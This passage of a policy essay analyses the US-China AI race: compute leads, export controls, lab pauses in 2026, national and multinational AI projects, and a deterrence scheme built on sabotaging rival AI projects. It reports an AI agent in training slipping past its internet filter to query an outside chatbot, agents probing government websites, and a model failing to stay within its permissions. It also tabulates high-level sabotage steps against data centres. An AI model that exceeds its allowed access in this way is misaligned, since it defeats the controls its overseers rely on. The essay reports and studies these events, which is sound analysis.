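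Copying can also shorten the lag. The central case assumes that a follower's algorithms improve threefold a year, but Scher estimates 16- to 60-fold for developers who are catching up. At those rates, even the 14-fold gap in ownership produces a lag of only five and a half to seven months. If China can use a fifth as much compute as the American companies and also catches up at Scher's rates, the lag should be just three to four months. Most of the measured gaps are longer, so at least one of these corrections is probably too strong.

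One way to copy a stronger model is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic blames distillation, smuggling and foreign data centres for Chinese laboratories staying so close. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it sells the models that others would be copying. The Decoder also reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trails American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, and suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model trained on another model's answers may learn least about the subjects on which that model refuses to answer.

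National totals also include much compute that never trains a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used only about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and about half of OpenAI's went to inference. America's lead in research compute would be smaller than its lead in total compute if Chinese companies put a larger share of their chips into research than American companies do. It could also be larger, because China's chips are spread over many companies with their own customers.

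AISI's comparison may understate the lead because it measures the time between public releases. A developer that holds back a finished model for months is further ahead than its release dates suggest. With so many adjustments available, agreement between the formula and the measurements is weak evidence for the formula. Still, both give a lead of months, even though one side owns 14 times as many chips as the other.

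### How export controls are meant to lengthen the lead

Export controls are meant to widen the gap by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them. In the central case, each halving of the compute available to Chinese developers adds three months to the American lead. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic likewise argues in a policy paper that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Anthropic has an interest in the controls because they also hold back its competitors.

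The American rules have changed repeatedly since October 2022. Nvidia first responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but nearly the same arithmetic speed as the chips they replaced. The US government barred their sale to China a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but enough memory bandwidth to be good at inference. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government restricted sales in April 2025. It allowed sales again in July, but China then restricted imports.

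Much the same happened with the H200, a far stronger chip. After Washington cleared it for sale, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block it, according to the newsletter AI Central. The think tank IFP writes that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approval. Later that month Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said the company had the approvals and would restart production. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster. If all 250,000 chips reached China, they would shorten the American lead by less than two weeks, but a few million would shorten it by much more.

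While it was allowing these sales, the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

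The rule counts linked data centres together so that a customer cannot split a large order among several sites. It can also apply to chips already installed. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the US government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

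If the rule cut off every chip that Chinese companies rent abroad, their usable compute would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents and the American lead would grow by about two months. The real effect will probably be smaller. The bureau will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also relies on data centres to find out who owns their customers. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so nobody can measure its effect yet.

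### Do the controls make the race worse?

Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, measured by the chips' rated speed. China set up a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in 2024, and Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers.

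These efforts haven't closed the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. China is becoming less dependent on American chips while falling further behind in total supply. Beijing has blocked the H20 and H200, which shows that it will accept a shortage now to become independent later. Some of the shortage is therefore China's own doing, and lifting the American controls would not necessarily end it.

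The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that the controls rest on the belief that whoever first builds AI of human ability will gain a decisive advantage, and that acting on this belief persuades China that it is true. The United States or China might then consider attacking the other's data centres. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, if it thought American companies were about to succeed. Epoch AI finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which gives Beijing a strong reason to leave Taiwan's factories alone, but it might still take the risk if it feared permanent defeat.

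The Cairo Review also went too far in claiming that American policy would prevent progress on an international safety regime. In September 2026, with the controls still in force, the two countries set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline requires much less trust than an agreement to slow down.

Supporters of the controls reply that the controls give the United States bargaining power. China has little reason to accept a joint pause if it can compete on equal terms, but more if it expects to lose the race. On this view, the United States should give up its advantage only as part of an agreement. Critics answer that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, and that the controls reduce the already low trust between the two governments. They add that the governments that imposed the controls never offered a pause in return, and that unused leverage only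 makes China more anxious.

Under the race model, a longer lead brings more safety only if the rival's fear of losing grows more slowly than the lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies a related model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, to Amodei's plan for slowing down while keeping the controls. In one of that model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting because it increasingly fears a catastrophe, not because it runs short of chips. In that case, controls can give the leader some months, but sharing evidence of the danger with Beijing might do more to bring about a joint slowdown.

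### What leaders have done with a lead

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, both times after its own agents had misbehaved. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and affected reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. For two weeks, OpenAI halted the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

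The second pause had no fixed length. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

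OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). As far as outsiders know, OpenAI has not quantified the cost of any of these steps.

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, mainly so that Anthropic can protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it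 if necessary. Anthropic has moved "dozens" of employees to this work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

Amodei called the setback "very substantial", given how close the American companies are. In the central case, six weeks are worth about as much as 37 per cent more compute. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report on the essay, notes that Amodei expects Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale work to recover part of the lost time, but far from all of it.

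Anthropic had given up more time earlier in the year. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, quotes the remark. Holding back a release costs revenue, but it need not slow research as much, because the developer can keep using the model internally.

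Both delays came after Anthropic had weakened its promise to stop. Its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is partly reasonable, because a company that stops when it is level with a careless rival may let the rival pull ahead. But a promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead gives no protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

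### Whether the lead is long enough, and who decides to spend it

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he estimates that the United States leads China by at most 12 months and that the gaps between American companies are a few months. A single company that stopped for a year would fall behind its American rivals long before Chinese developers caught up. The leading American companies could use the whole lead over China only if they all slowed down together.

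It would be hard to gain much more time by adding compute. In the central case, a one-year lead takes a 15-fold advantage in compute, and a two-year lead takes 225-fold. If progress is twice as fast, even one year takes 225-fold. The United States has a 5- to 14-fold advantage over China, depending on what one counts. That is enough for a few months of testing and for better security, but not for a research programme of one or two years. Zvi, the commentator behind thezvi, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if Chinese developers are better at following than at advancing on their own. If he is right, the same compute advantage gives a longer lead than these figures imply.

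A leader also has reasons not to use its lead to slow down. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He adds that both were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's first essay. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its own delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors may not have seen a six-week delay as much of a sacrifice.

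In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges a conflict in his strategy. He argues that Anthropic can do more to pull other companies towards safer practices if it leads, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. A company that believes this will always have a respectable reason to stay ahead. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

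Both companies gave up time in 2026, which shows that leaders will sometimes do so. Anthropic did it without an incident to force it. But the pauses with a known length lasted weeks, and the companies chose the dates and the conditions for starting again. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining begins. In its share prospectus, filed in October, Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month. False statements there carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and might be able to confirm such dates in future, but according to Zvi the laboratories have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised.

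## Pooling a country's compute in one national project

A government could end the race among its own AI companies by merging their work into one secured project, with the country's best chips, its power supply and its leading researchers. The project should be further ahead of foreign developers than any single company is. It could then use part of that lead for safety work without waiting for competitors to agree.

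### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will be in charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expects officials to act late and then abruptly, as they did with Covid-19 and the atomic bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a first grant of $6,000, and the full-scale bomb effort began only in December 1941, nine months after the British government had concluded that a bomb was inevitable.

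Aschenbrenner argues that a private company cannot protect its model weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Protecting them would take extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring and physical defence of data centres, much of which only a government can provide. He also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow during a takeoff. For example, safety measurements might be ambiguous just as intelligence agencies reported signs that China had stolen the weights, and somebody would have to decide within days whether to delay the next training run by three months. Competing laboratories would have to coordinate before any of them could risk the delay. Aschenbrenner admits that he isn't confident a government would handle this well, but he thinks startups would do worse.

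For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff, intelligence officers and data-centre builders. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, a breakthrough might reach the Chinese government before the American one, and America's chips would give it little real lead. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed insiders, and the published report is redacted, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is.

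Most of the specialists, including some inside the government, thought officials would be bad at running such a project day to day. The Harrises therefore propose a partnership in which companies do the research while the government supervises security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had a different purpose when it asked Congress to "establish and fund" a project that would race to acquire AI with general human ability. The sentence that Berg and Ho quote from its request doesn't mention safety. A project with this goal could end competition among American companies and still race as hard as possible against China.

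### What Apollo-scale spending would buy

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 how large a training run a national project could afford. They assume that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, matching NASA's share of GDP at the height of Apollo, and that 80 per cent of the money goes on hardware. At the time, a dollar spent on H100s bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic. If chips give 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year, three years of spending buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.3², or 3.99, times what the first year's money buys. The project would end up with

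0.8 × 3.99 × 244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s

This is the speed of about 17 million H100s. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation. Berg and Ho also assume 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast:

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

A training run of this size would be about 240 times as large as Grok 4's. Berg and Ho thought it possible by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

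Berg and Ho checked the result by extrapolating from Nvidia's sales to American customers. If the project took over nearly all the AI chips in the country, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They say these could do 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the utilisation and arithmetic of the first method, the figure is closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹, which fits their overall estimate of 2 × 10²⁹.

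Electricity is the weaker part of the estimate. Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use. Developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the project could use most of it. The project could also expand a site under construction at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, using 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's. Large power plants have usually taken about five years to build, so the plan depends on the government giving the project priority at every stage where it would otherwise have to wait.

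The figure of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to run about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 30 gigawatts, or about 15 if the whole fleet became 40 per cent more efficient in each of the next two years. Berg and Ho seem to have multiplied the chips' power draw by their utilisation, but a chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed usually draws far more than 40 per cent of its rated power. A project that needed 15 gigawatts could not run on the new gas plants alone.

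More chips and power would not remove every delay. Developers normally test their methods in a series of larger and larger runs, and each run has to finish before the next can use its results. Berg and Ho suggest that this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. They also note that a government might start a national project because of a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of new chips.

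### What the state could add to private money

Since Berg and Ho published their estimate, private spending has overtaken the project they imagined. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, nearly the same amount the government would spend over three years at the Apollo program's share of GDP. Not all of that is for AI, but the five largest American owners of AI compute already had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If their stock has grown as fast as the world's, it passed 27 million during 2026.

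The government could still put chips under one authority. A project with all the chips of those five owners would have about eight times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest user among the laboratories, had. That advantage is equivalent to about nine months in the last section's central case. Berg and Ho more cautiously estimate that merging resources would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year, even with no new money.

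In practice, the project couldn't use all of those chips for research. Many of them run search engines, advertising and paid AI services, and the revenue helps pay for new chips. If a government took them all, it would gain one very large training run but interrupt investment in more computing power.

China could pool its chips too. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers together can use more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A Chinese national project could therefore start with more compute than the leading American laboratory if the American companies stayed separate. If both countries pooled all their compute, the American lead would be about seven months, as in the most complete count in the previous section.

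Better security might add more to the lead than extra chips would, because a thief who copies a model's weights needs none of the compute that went into training them. But pooling existing chips conflicts with protecting them. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes several teams that studied whether an existing data centre could be made secure against a hostile state and tentatively concluded that it could not. One defence requires servers to stand well away from the building's walls, so that nobody outside can read their electromagnetic signals. The paper concludes that the project needs a new site, designed for security from the start. Its builders could move chips there from other data centres, but construction would use up some of the time the project was meant to gain.

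The Harrises also describe an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a multibillion-dollar site for six months, and they estimate that preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Staffing is a harder problem because many of the leading researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals. The Harrises regard this as a serious espionage risk, but a project that excluded these researchers would lose some of the people it needs most.

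With a single project, the state could also halt all leading American AI work at once. The companies that paused work in 2026 chose their own dates and conditions, and each had to consider what its competitors would do. The Harrises would have the project stop after a serious security breach, after evidence that people could not control the AI, or when oversight seemed likely to fail. However, a government can stop laboratories by law without owning them, so the power to halt is a weak reason for merging them.

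### Contracts, emergency powers and nationalisation

Aschenbrenner doubts that the government would need to nationalise anything. In *Situational Awareness*, he imagines a joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government, set up through defence contracts, with laboratories agreeing "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" to merge. He models this on the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Boeing built the B-29 bomber and later used what it learned from military aircraft to develop its 707 airliner. Companies in the AI project could likewise sell civilian products after the most dangerous period.

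Investors would still want a return on the chips they paid for. *America's Superintelligence Project* suggests sharing profits from any model the project can safely sell, perhaps in proportion to each laboratory's market value when it joined. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. The Harrises also want Congress to grant money that doesn't expire at the end of the financial year, since a budget dispute could otherwise freeze the project.

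Government contracts would not necessarily end the race, because AI companies could compete for them as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A laboratory could also refuse to join the national project and continue alone. To end the race at home, the government would have to persuade every leading developer to join, or forbid those outside the project from training comparable models.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers, which could help the project obtain chips, turbines and transformers. Orders for the Manhattan Project had similar priority, and Berg and Ho note that the government used the act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their assumption that officials could also requisition electricity from nearby power plants is doubtful because Congress let the act's requisition powers lapse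 in 1953. The government would probably need other authority or a new law.

Nationalisation would give the government the laboratories themselves, but it would be slow and expensive if they did not consent, and their researchers could resign. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Press reports value Anthropic alone at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which equals six to eight years of spending at the Apollo programme's share of GDP.

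### What the US government has set up so far

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science, and put the Department of Energy in charge. Supporters compared it to the Manhattan Project. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Darío Gil, the mission's director, wants to double within a decade the productivity and impact of the $1 trillion the country spends on research and development each year.

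Scientists in national laboratories, universities and companies apply in teams for funding from the Genesis Mission. The mission chose 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The projects cover fields including energy, health, space and national security, and the teams usually keep ownership of their inventions. This arrangement does not merge the leading AI laboratories or give the government authority over their training runs.

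The mission is also small compared with Apollo. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Even if the mission spent all $7.5 billion in one year, that would be 3 per cent of Berg and Ho's annual budget and less than a sixth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would give the mission about $468 million. Gil said that a lack of funding was holding the mission back. He has also disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

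The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force for coordinating policy, though it sounds more like the project in Aschenbrenner's forecast. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It will also examine how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to hacks and other AI incidents. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not act as a research laboratory, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the government has not presented it as a conventional regulator.

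Its name comes from an order Trump signed five days earlier, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. The Department of Energy now describes ordinary scientific projects as super intelligence because of the same order. A related Justice Department task force, announced in November, coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

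These bodies could still lead to a larger project. The specialists interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* thought the Department of Energy would most likely own it, because the department has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. The force's report might recommend something more ambitious. STL.News quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests that such a project might put speed ahead of caution.

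### Power in a few hands

A project that succeeded in protecting a superintelligence from theft and making it obey would create a different danger, because a handful of people would control the most powerful technology in the world. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Secrecy would make abuse harder to notice, because few people would know what the project was doing.

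Aschenbrenner replies in *Situational Awareness* that private control would be worse. He argues that the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas elected governments already control nuclear weapons under laws, courts and constitutional limits that have lasted for centuries. He adds that the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

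His comparison with the military counts generals' ability to refuse illegal orders as a protection, but leaves out that AI could weaken it. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom may refuse. AI agents that obey whoever controls them could replace many of these people. Constitutional limits would then depend on how the project trained its AI and who could give it instructions.

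The Harrises recommend that several people independently approve major decisions. Overseers should talk directly to researchers, not just to managers, and staff should have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they do. The project should keep a record of who uses its models. If an AI becomes unusually persuasive, nobody should be able to consult it alone. These safeguards must be in place before the AI is powerful, since people who already control a powerful AI may be able to block later reforms. But each check takes time and shares secrets with more people, and the project is meant to be fast and secret. A government in a hurry would be tempted to postpone the checks.

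A merger would also remove the limited checks that companies place on one another. Today, a researcher who distrusts one laboratory can work for another, and a customer can switch. The government can investigate a company without admitting a failure of its own, but in a national project the government would be supervising its own work. Several laboratories may also try different ways of making AI safe, whereas a single project could repeat the same mistake in every system it builds.

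However, the present checks have not worked especially well. Competition gives each company a reason to match its rivals' lower standards, and OpenAI's safety framework explicitly allows it to do so. A national project could also keep separate teams. The Manhattan Project developed uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel, so it did not depend on a single design. Separate teams could preserve different safety methods, but they would not be independent of the government.

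### How a rival might respond

China would notice the project. Everyone the Harrises consulted agreed that its electricity use would be impossible to hide. *America's Superintelligence Project* predicts that China would speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project. China makes many of the generators, transformers and other parts that American data centres need, and is the only supplier of some. It could delay deliveries without announcing a ban, and American buyers might mistake the delays for an ordinary shortage.

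In the Harrises' worst case, Chinese spies wait until the Americans are close to superintelligence, steal what they need and then sabotage the American project. The Harrises therefore argue that the project must include offensive operations against Chinese AI from its first day. These operations could give the Americans more time, but they would also confirm Beijing's fear that the United States was seeking permanent dominance.

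In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, argue that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would probably lead to extreme escalation. They say the project's supporters assume China would accept either lasting American dominance or the risk that the United States would lose control of its AI. They expect China would act before either happened.

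The Harrises answer that the race has already started. Days after American companies announced $100 billion for the Stargate data-centre programme, China announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure, which the Harrises value at $275 billion after adjusting for local prices. They doubt that China could try much harder. But China later blocked imports of Nvidia chips, which shows that its government did not always put immediate AI progress first. A declared American bid for superintelligence might change those priorities.

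In the race model, fewer teams make a disaster less likely, but a large enough rise in enmity can cancel the gain. A national project is therefore safer only if it reduces the number of competitors without greatly increasing what the remaining rival expects to lose.

A government that pooled its country's compute would still have to decide how much danger to accept. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders afraid of losing to a rival would accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI. Pooling compute within one country would not remove those leaders' fear of losing to a foreign rival.

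### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from attempting such projects. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

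Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the rival has reason to interfere before the project finishes. The rival may be destroyed along with everyone else if the project loses control of its AI, and may be at the project's mercy if it keeps control. A government that expects interference will see little point in spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM a description of the present situation as well as a proposal, because large AI projects are already easy to sabotage.

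They set out a series of increasingly severe actions:

| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and break into their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Steal weights, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Delete code or launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power plants that supply them |
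| Wider conflict | Attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

A single national project would be difficult to defend. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building one on the surface, and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still breach its security, and a rival could interfere during the years of construction.

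The result might be a stalemate that delays superintelligence without a lengthy negotiation. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect it to last on its own. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and tell one another which actions they would respond to, and how. Because terrorists and reckless governments might not be deterred by threats, they propose controls on chips to keep the technology away from them.

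### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Hendrycks and colleagues give no formula, but the rival's choice comes down to a simple comparison. Sabotage is worthwhile if

s × H > C

where s is the chance that it works, H is the harm the rival expects from letting the project continue, and C is the cost of the attack, including retaliation. For deterrence, the government planning the project must also believe that its rival would see the choice this way.

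A rival can only sabotage a project it knows about. A new desert compound drawing 15 gigawatts would be easy to find, but an intelligence explosion may not need one. If better algorithms can produce it on chips already running, satellite images would show the same buildings before and during it, so the rival would need to know what the chips were calculating. Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could learn this, since a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program might expose a company's discussions. But if AI progress were several times faster than it is today, information that took three months to collect could arrive too late.

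States would also have to agree on what justified an attack. A nuclear test is a clear event, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually. By Anthropic's measure, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, but no particular percentage marks the start of a bid for dominance. A state will attack ordinary companies if it sets the threshold too low, and may act too late if it sets the threshold too high.

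Hendrycks and colleagues treat fully autonomous AI research as the main danger, and they acknowledge that setting thresholds has no purely technical solution. They propose inspections, which states under threat of sabotage would have an incentive to allow in order to show that their data centres were only serving customers. Later, an AI might inspect a site's code and report only whether the site was keeping to the agreed limits, without revealing company secrets. This method is speculative, and a state would have to trust the inspecting AI.

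Dispersed computing weakens the threat of sabotage. Sabotaging one compound might stop a national project, but a rival might have to attack many sites to disable a laboratory like OpenAI, which rents from five cloud companies whose data centres also serve other businesses. Attacking many sites is at the top of Hendrycks and colleagues' table of actions, next to wider conflict, so dispersal lowers s and raises C. Intelligence specialists told the Harrises that the links between sites would be too vulnerable for one superintelligence cluster to be spread across several states. This vulnerability may limit the largest training runs, but experiments and automated researchers can run at separate sites.

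Even a successful attack might only delay the project. In the central case from the last section, destroying half of a developer's chips delays it by about three months. If the United States had five times China's compute, China would have to destroy 80 per cent of the American compute to bring the two level. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that a developer can store a secure copy of the weights fairly easily, so the model would probably survive. Repeated sabotage could extend the delay, but each attack would increase the risk of war.

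Secret attacks are the least likely to provoke a war, but they deter poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer may blame a spoiled run on a software fault and try again. Deterrence requires the developer to know that its rival can and will interfere. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want every state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but a state that proves its abilities also shows its opponent which weaknesses to fix. Sabotage could even make an accident more likely, because someone who secretly alters a powerful model's weights or training data can't be sure the result will be less dangerous.

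The nuclear comparison is also weak because mutual assured destruction threatens a response after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a project whose danger is still uncertain. Between 1945 and the first Soviet test in 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it did not attack the Soviet bomb programme. An American president might reasonably doubt that Beijing would risk a war over a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that a state can begin with quieter measures and that superintelligence threatens its rivals more than a first atomic bomb did. Leaders who aren't convinced that superintelligence is possible will put H much lower, and neither they nor their opponents will give the threat much weight.

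## Sharing compute in a multinational project

Foreign rivals of a national project can race it, give in or sabotage it. Several researchers have proposed that states instead build the most advanced AI together, in data centres they govern jointly. Each member would own part of the result and have a say in how fast the work went, so it would have less to fear from losing a race. In the race model, fewer teams and lower enmity each usually reduce the risk of disaster. Members would have to stop or limit their own largest training runs, or the shared project would just be another competitor.

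### Four designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most sweeping design. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Its researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving the first ones safe. Hausenloy and colleagues want control before training begins because a model might become dangerous during training, and inspecting it afterwards would be too late. They don't give a voting rule, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

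Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific, though it warns that many of its details are probably wrong. Its model is Intelsat, which ran the first global network of commercial communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founders so that China is more likely to join later.

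A third design, from 2026, is the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). It would gather the chips for both training and inference at a few remote sites and monitor how members used the AI. It would have a strong executive, like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under common control in 1952. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch the chips off to prevent abuse.

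Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, builds up to a shared project through four institutions:

- Domestic rules require developers to report their largest training runs and later to get approval for them.
- An International AI Agency sets common standards and inspects data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear sites.
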